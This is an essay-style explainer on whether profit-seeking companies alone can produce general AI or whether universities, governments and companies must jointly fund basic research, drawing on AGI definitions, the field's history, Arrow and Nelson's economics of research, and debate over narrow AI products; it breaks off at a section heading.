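# Can business incentives alone produce general AI, or must universities and companies fund the basic research together?

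## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers, investors and officials disagree about who has to pay for the research needed to build it. One side expects profit-seeking companies to get there on their own by selling something useful, spending the income on a more capable system, and repeating the process. The other side thinks companies neglect the long and uncertain research on which general AI depends, so governments, universities and companies must fund that research together. Versions of the argument go back at least to the early 1980s.

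### General AI and narrow AI

Narrow AI is easier to define than general AI. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, Pennachin and Goertzel use the term for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving a car. A fraud detector is also narrow AI. They describe a general system as one that solves many kinds of complex problems in many domains and runs itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", though few later definitions include worries.

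Later definitions differ mostly in how much they require of a system. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require a system to match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

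A system could pass either of these tests and fail the other. A machine that did most paid work but forgot everything overnight would pass OpenAI's test but fail the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. A machine with the all-round ability of one good graduate would pass their test but might fail OpenAI's, because it might still do worse than specialists in most jobs.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind (now part of Google), distinguishes two levels of general AI. A "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while a "full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. Legg expects three to six years between the two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "The full range of human cognitive work" is closer to Legg's full AGI.

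At the low end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, explains the reasoning that a system's generality is separate from its cleverness. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Others think humans should not be the yardstick. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions, partly on the ground that human cognition is not very general.

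The funding dispute depends partly on how AGI is defined, because the same evidence can make "companies produced AGI" true under one definition and false under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported under only one of five families of definition, the one that measures task performance. It was not supported under three others, and it could not be decided under the economic family without evidence of machines replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is a good reason to ask anyone who says the dispute is settled which definition they are using.

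### Basic and applied research

*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) uses the US National Science Foundation's definitions of basic and applied research. Basic research is study aimed at understanding a subject "without specific applications in mind", while applied research is aimed at a specific, recognised need.

Basic research differs from applied research in its purpose, whoever pays for it. Companies have done some famous basic research. Wallace Carothers had no practical objective when he began studying long-chain molecules at the chemical company DuPont, and the work led to nylon. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson did astrophysics at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, because it was relevant to microwave transmission and communication satellites. The complaint against companies is therefore that they do too little basic research,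 since much of its value goes to other people. The line between basic and applied research is also blurry, as Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge. A study of why a language model invents facts could count as either, and a company that got a subsidy for only one kind would have an incentive to label the study that way.

### Three separate claims

Someone who says "the market will build AGI" could mean that business incentives would produce it eventually, that they would produce it sooner than joint funding would, or that companies would end up with the same methods and the same understanding of intelligence as a jointly funded effort. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two.

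The claims also need different evidence. If one company built AGI, that would show that companies can do it, at least when they start with the same science. Claims about speed are harder to settle, because testing them requires comparing what happened with a history that never took place. Judging claims about methods and understanding requires examining the systems and whether their makers know why they work.

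Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*, a report from a 2018 conference in Prague, shows how easily people confuse these. It describes a panel of six technology investors who agreed that venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years. General AI looked much further off, so they would not fund it. From this the reporter concluded that no startup would ever stumble upon AGI. But a ten-year deadline is evidence only that one kind of investor won't pay yet, and much weaker evidence about what companies could do in the long run or what investors would do if the goal looked closer.

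*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) defends the claim about understanding. It separates an engineer's question (does the system work?) from a scientist's (does it work for the reasons I believed?). A bridge that bears a load settles only the engineer's question. A company can sell a system that works without knowing why it works, so the market could produce general AI and leave the scientist's question unanswered.

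In *Laughable Madness*, Thórisson goes further and argues that nobody will build general AI without a proper theory of intelligence. Thórisson calls present-day AI "theory-free" and compares its builders to alchemists, who had impressive tools but did not know what matter was made of. If that is right, business incentives alone can never produce general AI unless they also produce that theory. In 2024 Thórisson judged the systems of the day "pretty dumb", which looks much less convincing given what the models of 2026 can do in mathematics. Their abilities considerably weaken the comparison with alchemy, though the theory is still missing.

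### Three positions

Those who think the market suffices argue that many companies try different routes, customers reward the ones that work, and the income pays for the next attempt. In 2024 OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, summarised one such argument, which favours experimentation "driven by market demand" under light regulation. Its cautionary example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the plants, laboratories and staff of the atomic bomb project in 1946. That is an argument against government ownership, but it is compatible with public grants for basic research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also sees a case for resisting nationalisation, and describes a model in which companies open to international investors lead the development of AGI. He thinks the status quo already roughly fits this model, which includes government regulation and assistance as well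 as market incentives.

The best evidence that business incentives alone can produce general AI would be companies paying for open-ended research out of product income and finding the decisive ideas in their own laboratories. This view would be much harder to defend if all the companies got stuck on the same problem and none would pay to work on it because no product depended on the answer.

Others hold that public or university-led funding is necessary. Their reasons include investors' short deadlines and the missing theory that Thórisson describes. They can also cite a survey of 475 researchers by the field's largest society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Salvaggio reports that 76% of them thought scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026, and even at face value it suggests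 only that general AI needs new ideas, which companies might fund. The position would have stronger support if a publicly funded laboratory made a breakthrough that companies had declined to fund. A company that reached general AI through basic research it had paid for itself would nearly refute it.

People on this side, though, sometimes want public money without basic research, or the reverse. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority in supplies. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* discusses the Manhattan Project and the Apollo missions, and says that companies did essential work on both but the government did the planning. Thórisson, who wants far more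 basic research, calls the Commission's plan madness. The original Manhattan Project had tested physics to build on, and he thinks an AGI programme would have nothing comparable.

Another view is that companies can finish what public research started. The Prague investors, who also held this view, wanted governments to pay until a few workable approaches existed, after which startups and private investors could take up the most promising. Akcigit and colleagues provide some economic support for this. They fitted a model of the whole economy to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006 and found that public research makes private research more productive, which leads firms to do more research. Their model is not about AI, but the mechanism could well apply.

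Evidence that companies built working general systems from ideas developed in publicly funded laboratories would confirm this view. The view would fail if the important ideas were the companies' own, or if companies used up the ideas they inherited and could not replace them. It is a little too easy to defend, since almost any technology draws on some public research. Its supporters need to say whether they think that research was needed only once or has to continue, because the two have very different consequences for a government's budget.

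### How the dispute arose

AI research began with the aim of general intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. McCarthy was at Dartmouth and Minsky at Harvard, while their co-authors Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon worked for IBM and Bell Labs, so the field's founding document was a joint effort of universities and companies.

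McCarthy sought money from a charity, the Rockefeller Foundation. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, he and Shannon met one of its directors in June 1955, and the director was unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. The proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" followed about two months later.

General systems proved very hard to build. Mainstream AI turned to special-purpose programs for particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Pei Wang still updates. McCarthy complained in 1983 that the field needed more basic research, and Nils Nilsson, another of its early leaders, was still pressing for general-purpose systems in 2005.

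By then a small group had set out to revive the original aim under a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Wang and Ben Goertzel proposed a workshop on general intelligence for AAAI's annual conference in the early 2000s, and Thórisson recalls that the society rejected the proposal two years in a row. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that AGI had acquired a bad reputation, as if it were a perpetual motion machine. About 40 researchers came to the group's own workshop in 2006, and a conference series followed in 2008. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference now wanted to talk about human-level general intelligence, and he considered this progress.

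Goertzel also predicted that a single exciting announcement would make the field grow rapidly, and that a renaissance would come in five to fifteen years. This was a good guess. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off from 2012, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But the excitement came largely from outside Goertzel's community, and large companies soon described their own results as steps towards AGI.

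### Why there has been no clean test

There has been no clean test of whether business incentives alone can produce general AI. Such a test would start companies and a joint programme with the same knowledge and money, keep them apart, and compare the results. Thórisson traces the ideas behind today's models to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified model of the nerve cell, and then to the first artificial neural networks, SNARC in 1951 and the Perceptron in 1957. Companies inherited decades of publicly funded research in this line of work. Their record shows what business incentives can do with that inheritance, but nobody can observe what companies would have done without it.

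Companies have been involved in academic AI since IBM and Bell Labs staff helped write the Dartmouth proposal, so the academic side of the comparison isn't purely academic either. In the years before ChatGPT, there was also no rival public effort to compare with the companies' work. Futurism noted that, as of 2018, no government had made general AI a high priority in its budget.

As of December 2026, companies build the most capable AI systems, and some industry leaders think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had come. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society replied that neither of them named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The old prediction that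 people who wanted to build AGI would never find private money has clearly failed, but it is still unclear whether joint funding by universities and companies would have been quicker or taught us more about intelligence.

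## Why might companies spend too little on basic research?

Long before anyone spoke of AGI, economists argued that profit-seeking companies underfund basic research. Their argument is about knowledge in general, so it applies to general AI only as far as general AI resembles other discoveries, and in some ways it doesn't. In the classic version, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow, then at the American research institute RAND, asked whether competition leads a society to put the right amount of money into invention. He treated invention as the production of knowledge, which is hard to sell.

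### Why knowledge is hard to sell

One reason is that knowledge is indivisible. Any number of people can use the same fact at once, passing it on costs almost nothing, and a factory needs the same design knowledge to make ten engines as to make a thousand. Once a fact exists, society benefits most if everyone who can use it gets it free. But then the discoverer earns nothing from it and has no financial reason to look for the next one. If the discoverer charges for it, some people who would have benefited go without.

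It is hard to charge everyone who benefits from a discovery. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the tests. So does an inventor who hears the result and tries chemically related metals, and so does anyone who uses what that inventor finds. A patent system that paid the original testers in full would have to trace all these benefits, and real patent systems don't do this. Secrecy doesn't fully protect the knowledge either, because a product reveals some of it and employees take more of it to their next job. The funder therefore gets only part of the discovery's total value, the captured share, and the rest is spillover.

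Companies may also spend too little on basic research because its results are uncertain. Arrow concluded that risky projects get less money than their expected returns would justify. He imagined an economy in which people could buy a contract for every eventuality, such as wheat to be delivered only if the rains fail. A company there could sell off the risk of any project and judge it purely on its expected return. In real economies, insurance and shares transfer some of the risk, but both weaken incentives. A homeowner with fire insurance takes less care with matches, and a laboratory insured against failure would not try very hard to succeed, since the insurer couldn't easily tell bad luck from bad work. Shares spread the risk among many owners, but the managers then no longer receive the full reward for good decisions.

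A large corporation can partly insure itself against failed research by running many projects, each small compared with its revenue, so that the successes pay for the failures. Arrow called this an imperfect solution. It doesn't help with a project so big that its failure would ruin the company.

A company that can't use its own discovery might try to sell it to one that can. Arrow noticed a paradox in such sales. The buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until the seller explains it, and by then the buyer has it without paying. A cautious buyer might offer the average value of similar information in the past, which is too little for an unusually good idea and too much for a poor one.

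These problems are all worse for basic research, because its results are used mainly in other research. It is harder to charge a scientist for building on an idea than to charge a factory for using it, and harder to predict what the idea will be worth. Secrecy also does more harm. Early in a field, nobody knows which approach will work, so Arrow wanted researchers to start many lines of research and drop the less promising ones as results came in. To do that, they all need to see each other's results, which competing companies have good reason to keep secret.

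Arrow wanted the government, or some other body that doesn't need to make a profit, to fund research. He also wanted a more active role for research institutes funded by industry, government and private philanthropy, which is close to what supporters of joint funding want for AI. But he admitted that it would be very hard to decide how much to spend and to make sure the recipients spent it well.

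C. J. Hitch, also of RAND, gave an example of the second problem in a comment printed with Arrow's chapter. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and the US Army Air Corps bought the one that flew best. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and paid for development. The companies risked nothing, tended to promise too much, and faced no competition once they had the contract.

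Showing that markets spend too little on basic research is only half of the case for public money. Richard Nelson, who had published an argument similar to Arrow's while at RAND, came to think that both of them had relied too heavily on "market failure". In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he objects that pointing out what markets do badly doesn't explain what universities do well. Anyone who wants universities to help build general AI has to explain that too.

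### Why some companies pay for it anyway

Nelson observed in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that some companies have much more to gain from basic research than others. Nobody can predict where such research will lead, so a company that makes one product will often be unable to use what it finds. A company with "fingers in many pies", a phrase of Nelson's that Akcigit and colleagues quote, has a better chance that one of its divisions can. This advantage comes from the range of a company's products rather than its size. Akcigit and colleagues give the example of the laser, which was used in printers, fibre-optic cables, bar code scanners, eye surgery and DVD players. A printer company that had paid to develop the laser would have earned nothing from its use in eye surgery.

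Having many products is different from having a monopoly. Arrow showed that a protected monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, because the invention will replace a profit the monopolist already earns. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year from an old product, and a new one that replaces it would bring in $12 billion. The invention is worth $2 billion a year to that company but the full $12 billion to a newcomer. Arrow conceded that a monopolist may be able to keep more of the value of its discoveries, but that advantage has to make up for the weaker incentive. The most willing private funder of basic research would therefore have many products but no profitable old business that a discovery might replace, which is an unusual combination.

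The economist Nathan Rosenberg asked in 1990 why companies do basic research with their own money. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the answers. Established companies can plan far ahead. Some find basic results by accident while working on something practical, and a few of those results have won Nobel Prizes. Researchers inside companies also have their own interests. A company may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and where a government is the only customer, a company can do basic research to show its competence.

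Several of these reasons still apply even if the company gives its results away. If a company has to do research to understand other people's research, spillovers can be a reason to do more, because a company with no scientists can't make much use of what its rivals publish.

These motives can weaken, though. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that basic and applied research together fell from 28% of American corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. The rest was development, the work of turning findings into products. Because these figures are shares, they show that companies gave research a lower priority, but not whether they spent less on it in absolute terms. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs had employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with PhDs. By the 1980s the better-known story was Xerox, which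 failed to profit from many of the inventions made at its California laboratory. Arora and colleagues also think that universities and the start-ups around them gave large companies an easier source of inventions than their own laboratories.

Companies can meet all of their own research needs and still do much less research than would be good for everyone else. Some people still think there is no problem to solve. The Cato Institute's *End Government Science Funding* argues that successful companies in rich countries make sure their research needs are met, with or without government help. It cites Edwin Mansfield's survey of 76 large American technology firms, which found that only around 3% of sales depended on university research. That finding is a useful check on grand claims for universities, but sales measure only what the companies took in, and the dispute is about what their customers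 and other firms gained.

### A company's investment test

Most of these considerations fit into one calculation. A company that cares only about profit should fund a project if

p × s × V / (1 + r)^T > C

Here p is the probability of success, V is the value of the discovery to everyone, and s is the share of that value the company captures. C is the cost today, and T is the number of years until the income arrives. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the company demands for waiting. A dollar due in fifteen years is worth about 12 cents now at a rate of 15%, but about 64 cents at 3%.

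The table shows what a hypothetical project is worth today under different assumptions. The project costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of producing something worth $100 billion.

| Who is deciding | s | r | T | Value today | Worth $1bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.2 | 15% | 15 years | $0.25bn | No |
| Society | 1 | 3% | 15 years | $6.4bn | Yes |
| Company with a 3% rate | 0.2 | 3% | 15 years | $1.28bn | Yes |
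| Society with a 15% rate | 1 | 15% | 15 years | $1.23bn | Yes |
| Company, shorter delay | 0.2 | 15% | 5 years | $0.99bn | No |
| Company, shorter delay and larger share | 0.3 | 15% | 5 years | $1.49bn | Yes |

The company turns the project down, even though the project's value to society is more than six times its cost. That value is about 26 times what the project is worth to the company. Spillovers account for a factor of five, and the company's higher discount rate accounts for a factor of slightly more than five. Neither alone would have stopped the project. The company would go ahead if it required a return of only 3% a year, even while capturing a fifth of the value, or if it captured all the value, even while requiring 15%.

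The two causes call for different remedies, though people often confuse them. Patents and subsidies address spillovers, while a high discount rate calls for a more patient owner, which needn't be a government. It is also debatable how much of the gap between 15% and 3% is a market failure. Because p already accounts for the chance of failure, a further allowance for risk makes sense only if investors can't diversify. Arrow thought they often can't, or can't without weakening the incentive to succeed. If the public should also demand a 15% return, the project is barely worth doing.

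At a rate like 15%, cutting the delay from fifteen years to five makes the project four times as valuable to the company, though it still falls just short. Publicly funded research could shorten the delay by taking a field through its slow early years, and it could also lower the cost. Nelson's literature survey, *The Economics of Invention* (1959), found that expected profit strongly motivates invention, and that the state of scientific knowledge affects what an invention costs and so how profitable it is. The Prague investors, with their limit of five to ten years, would have refused a fifteen-year project almost whatever it was worth. As this calculation would suggest, they wanted governments to go first.

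In the last row of the table, the company captures 30% of the value instead of 20%, which is more than enough for the project to go ahead. But if the company gets its larger share through secrecy, other people use the discovery less, which lowers its total value. Suppose secrecy raises s to 0.3 and cuts V from $100 billion to $70 billion. If the project succeeds, the company captures $21 billion instead of $20 billion, while society loses $30 billion of value. Patents have the same drawback when they cover things that other researchers need. Nelson says some holders of patents on scientific findings have used them to keep competing researchers out.

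The least reliable number in the calculation is p. In 2006, Nelson thought that neither he nor Arrow had properly understood the problem with treating uncertainty about research as a set of probabilities. In many cases the people involved never imagined what would happen, so they could hardly have estimated its probability. An essay on the website OpenMind similarly calls the benefits of basic research "essentially unmeasurable". A company considering general AI can choose a value for p, but it will be mostly a guess, and optimism can make it too high as easily as caution can make it too low. The calculation is useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect, but not for deciding how much to pay for general AI.

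### An estimate from French companies

Akcigit and colleagues tried to measure the share of basic research's value that companies fail to capture. They used 13,708 annual observations of French firms from 2000 to 2006, with separate figures for basic and applied research. Their method relies on Nelson's point about breadth. If companies that operate in many industries can use more of the results of basic research, they should do more of it relative to applied research.

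Firms in more industries do spend relatively more on basic research, with each additional industry associated with a rise of about three percentage points in the ratio of basic to applied spending. That rise is half the average ratio for a firm in a single industry. The causation might run the other way, with firms that are good at basic research expanding into new industries. To test this, Akcigit and colleagues used the fact that, until the 1980s, French governments had merged companies, often unrelated ones, into large conglomerates for reasons that had little to do with research. Firms that were partly state-owned in the mid-1980s were still active in about 1.5 more industries two decades later. When they used only the differences in breadth that came from this history, the link with basic research was stronger.

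They then used these patterns, together with patent citations and data on how firms grow and die, to estimate their model of the economy. In the model, companies fail to capture 68% of the spillovers that basic research creates across industries. The resulting misallocation of research lowers welfare by 4.6 percentage points, measured as the extra consumption people would need to be as well off as under an ideal research planner.

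The planner would raise the share of workers in research only from about 14% to 17%, but would raise the share of research workers doing basic research from about 7% to 40%. Applied research would shrink. Companies in the model do too much applied research, partly because an improvement that takes customers from a rival is worth more to the company than to society.

This makes an ordinary research subsidy a poor tool. The best single rate for all private research, about 30%, closes only 13% of the gap between the actual economy and the one a social planner would choose, since much of the money goes to applied work that companies were already doing too much of. Separate rates of 49% for basic research and 11% for applied close 61%. The gains persist until companies mislabel about half of their applied work as basic.

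In Akcigit and colleagues' model, public research encourages private research in a way that a subsidy alone can't. A basic discovery, from a company or a public laboratory, makes a product line easier to improve for about eight and a half years. During that time, an applied advance raises productivity by 7.9% on average, compared with 5.0% otherwise. The researchers suggest that cuts in American federal research funding, as a share of the economy, could explain about half of the measured decline in the productivity of American research. That is a rough calculation with a model fitted to French firms, and it deserves less weight than the other results.

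The size of the loss depends on the model's assumptions. Allowing for firms that can never do basic research reduced the loss to about two percentage points and the best subsidies to 42% for basic research and 4% for applied. Removing basic research from the model made the best policy a small tax on research. The case for subsidies therefore depends on basic research having the large spillovers estimated, although basic research deserved much more support than applied in every version with separate subsidies for the two.

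The study supports the view that much of the value of ordinary companies' basic research goes to others, and that aid for basic research does more good than aid for research of every kind. But it isn't evidence about AI companies, so the 68% figure can't be assumed to apply to AI. The data end in 2006, before the frontier labs (the organisations that train the most capable AI models) existed in their present form. The model also describes an economy that grows steadily through many small improvements, whereas general AI would change a large part of the economy at once and might come from a handful of companies. The study can't show what share of the value an AI company captures, or how much a government should spend on AI.

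### How general AI fits the argument

The spillovers from general AI should be very large. The Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan, who has studied the incentives to invent things that other people will later reuse, notes that such reuse brings increasing returns for society. General AI is about as reusable as an invention can be. The knowledge behind it also leaks in the ways Arrow described, through products that reveal something of how they work and through staff who move to rivals.

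Arrow found another reason why inventors may capture a smaller share of the value of very important inventions. Suppose a task costs $100 and an invention cuts that to $95. The inventor can charge a royalty of $5, leave the price at $100 and keep the whole gain. If the invention instead cuts the cost to $5, the inventor may earn most by setting the price at, say, $60, because many more people will buy. Each existing customer then saves $40. This happens even with a perfect patent and no leaks. Arrow tentatively called it a bias against major inventions.

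But a small share of a very large value can be enough to justify investing. In the hypothetical project above, a company that captured only 5% of the discovery's value, after a fifteen-year wait and at a 15% discount rate, would still invest if the discovery were worth more than about $1.6 trillion. A technology that could do much of the world's paid work could plausibly be worth that much.

General AI also avoids some of the obstacles that Arrow and Nelson described. In the model of Akcigit and colleagues, a company active in two industries out of ten can expect to use about a fifth of the extra applications of a basic discovery. A company that rents out a general AI system can sell to customers in all ten industries without owning a bank, a hospital or a factory. The buyer's paradox mostly disappears because customers pay to use the system, can try it first, and don't need to know how it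 works. AI research is also usually closer to practical use than astrophysics. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where researchers often seek deep understanding with practical problems in mind, which should shorten delays and let companies capture a larger share of the benefits.

A company has a strong incentive to pay for research that improves its own product and keeps it ahead, but a weaker one to pay for knowledge that its rivals will soon share. An explanation of why language models invent facts, for example, might help every company equally once it was public. Competition also limits profits, because if several companies offer similar systems, prices fall towards cost and most of the value goes to customers.

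Rivalry can also push spending too high. As Arora and colleagues point out, a company cares about winning market share, so a near-copy of someone else's invention can be profitable, while society only needs one of them to reach the market. Suppose five labs are each about to spend $1 billion on the same discovery, which will be worth $30 billion to whichever gets there first. A sixth lab with an equal chance can expect to win $5 billion on average for its $1 billion, so it joins. Society would probably have had the discovery anyway, so the sixth lab only brings it somewhat sooner and adds some protection in case the other five fail. The incentives change again if a lab can also profit from an intermediate product it makes on the way to general AI. Companies may also overspend if general AI harms people who neither buy nor sell it, because those losses don't appear in the companies' accounts.

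Companies could spend too much on AI in total and still neglect some of the basic research. High spending on AI therefore doesn't refute Arrow's argument that companies underinvest in basic research, and the neglect of one research topic doesn't show that they spend too little overall.

Companies may spend less on basic research than society would want and still produce general AI eventually. The economists in this literature compare what companies do with an ideal, and companies can fall well short of it while still doing a good deal of basic research. About 27% of the French firms did some. The company in the invented example refused to fund the research when success was fifteen years away, but it would have agreed at five years if it could keep a somewhat larger share. Such underfunding delays general AI, and private investors did eventually pay for work on it on a large scale.

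Anyone claiming that business incentives alone could never produce general AI would need to identify research that it requires and that no company would pay for at any stage, whether for profit, to attract good scientists or to keep up with rivals. Arrow's argument gives reasons to look for such research among results that are useful to everyone and hard to keep secret, but it doesn't establish that any exists.

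## Do profitable narrow systems lead to general AI or away from it?

A company that sells products on the way to general AI doesn't have to wait fifteen years for its first income. Narrow AI has usually been the easiest to sell, since a bank will buy a fraud detector long before anyone can offer it a system that does an employee's whole job. Some people expect a series of such products to lead to general AI. Others think it leads companies away, because the work that pleases customers is different from the work that makes a system general.

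A narrow product can help later research by bringing in income or by producing methods, data and software that a general system can use. It can do one without the other, as when a phone-answering business pays for a research laboratory but gives it no useful code, or a chess program earns nothing but produces a method that becomes widely used.

### Why narrow systems might lead to general AI

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) argued that the field's turn to special-purpose programs was starting to reverse, and that the new general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as an accountant uses a calculator for long multiplication. Nilsson didn't expect any narrow program to become a general one, but on this view every good narrow program on the market would make a future general system a little more capable.

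Building general AI out of narrow systems would still require a program that can select the right system for a task and interpret its output. A company that sells narrow systems has no particular reason to build that program.

In 2012, after the AI start-up Vicarious had raised $15 million, a commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* thought AGI more likely to grow out of a working driverless car than to come "from an academic program somewhere". To the commenter, evolution seemed to have worked this way, adding one narrow ability to another, so that a rat is less narrow than a spider. Another participant suggested a commercial reason. A car has to operate in a complicated world and would serve its passengers better if it understood more about their lives, so somebody would eventually build in that understanding.

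Others in the thread were unconvinced. One pointed out that the driverless car came from an academic programme. Another observed that a company could keep adding modules for walking, stacking objects and playing the guitar, but none of them would make it easier for the system to hold a conversation. There is also a limit to how much a car company needs to know, because a car can guess where its owner wants to go from past trips and the owner's phone, without understanding human psychology.

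A more modest argument is that methods carry over even if products don't. One participant mentioned a paper that had successfully applied the same new technique to understanding images and parsing sentences. But earlier in the thread, someone with a little industry experience had said that the learning method was often a small part of an applied project, and that most of the work went into preparing one kind of input and was useless for any other. These remarks come from anonymous commenters, but the two sides do need to settle how much of the money spent on a narrow product buys something reusable.

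### Why they might lead away from it

In his *First AAAI presidential message* (1983), John McCarthy argued that human-level AI would require fundamental new concepts and that too few people were looking for them. He quoted a colleague's worry that students wanted to join "big, build-it-now projects" in expert systems. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a speciality such as medical diagnosis. McCarthy thought that ever larger collections of rules might be very useful but would never reach human-level intelligence.

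Expert systems were not even reliably profitable. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, recount that the systems were too expensive for what they delivered, and that hundreds of AI companies went bankrupt. Anyone counting on expert systems to finance general AI would have earned little and, if McCarthy was right, gained little of technical use.

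McCarthy's complaint, though, is about short-term goals, which public agencies can set as well as companies. He listed the government first among the causes. In the early 1970s the US defence research agency, DARPA, had to start claiming short-term military relevance for everything it supported, and the National Science Foundation also moved money towards applications. He suspected that the chance to make money had "perhaps lured some people away" from research, but admitted he didn't know how many. In his notes for the message he gave a different main reason, that basic research in AI was very difficult and nobody could say precisely what the fundamental problems were.

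Nor did he object to narrow problems as such. Geneticists breed fruit flies because they are convenient for studying heredity, and McCarthy thought chess could be the fruit fly of AI. He disliked that chess programming had become a sport, in which people often won with faster hardware and published little about how their programs worked. A narrow problem could lead towards general AI if researchers chose it for what it would teach them.

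Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur, tried to do general research inside a business. Faggella's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22* describes how Voss sold his first company, spent ten years studying intelligence and then founded Adaptive AI, which automated companies' phone lines. Voss found that building human knowledge into the system by hand always produced good results more quickly and cheaply than making the system more general. "There are tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow," he said. He therefore set up a separate research company, AGI Innovations, and used the success of the phone business to fund it.

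This pressure can be strong. Suppose a company can hand-build a system for any one task for $1 million, while a general system would cost $100 million to develop and then $10,000 to set up for each task. For ten tasks, the company would spend $10 million on hand-built systems or about $100 million on the general one. The general system becomes cheaper only after about 100 tasks, and only if it does each of them as well as the hand-built version. Until then, a company that decides sensibly about each new customer will keep making its technology narrower.

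On the same figures, the pressure could end once someone has paid for the general system, because hand-building is then a hundred times as expensive for each further task. Voss expected something like this. He said narrow applications were better "until you get close to human level intelligence", and when Faggella asked when general systems would be good enough to sell, he mentioned eighteen months and three years. His separate company was a way to get through the time before then.

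Client work influenced which parts of Ben Goertzel's design for general AI his team built. In 2010 he had a 900-page description of the design and wanted about $25 million to build an "AGI toddler" with it. That would pay for 33 people at $130,000 each a year, plus hardware and an office, for five years. His team had already implemented perhaps 40% of the design, but Goertzel said that 40% of a brain doesn't give you 40% of what a brain can do. Beyond the core infrastructure, the team had largely chosen the parts that were useful for client projects at his company, Novamente, rather than the parts that would have made the best basis for AGI.

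This is good evidence that contract work can change the order in which a team builds things. It is much weaker evidence that contract work delayed general AI, because nobody knows whether the toddler would have worked if the team had built the other 60%. Goertzel was also asking for money at the time. He called his difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem because funders wanted an impressive demonstration first and he needed funding to produce one.

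Goertzel expects so little from narrow AI because of what he calls the core AGI hypothesis. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) restates it as the claim that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is a different kind of activity from building narrow ones. A programmer has to rework a typical narrow system when its task changes slightly. A company could therefore improve its narrow products for decades without getting closer to a system that adapts by itself. Voss held a similar view. His essay *Essentials of general intelligence* (Kurzweil Library) contrasts built-in specialities such as face recognition with a general ability to acquire new ones.

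*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists narrow successes that people mistook for progress towards general AI. Commentators greeted the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

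The paper's third example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which people had called a step toward general intelligence. That claim looks much more plausible now than it did in 2021, because GPT-3's successors can do many more kinds of work. Dreyfus was right that an impressive result doesn't prove there is a path to general AI. But some first steps turn out to be on such a path, and knowing about the fallacy doesn't help us tell in advance which ones.

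### How an intermediate product changes a race

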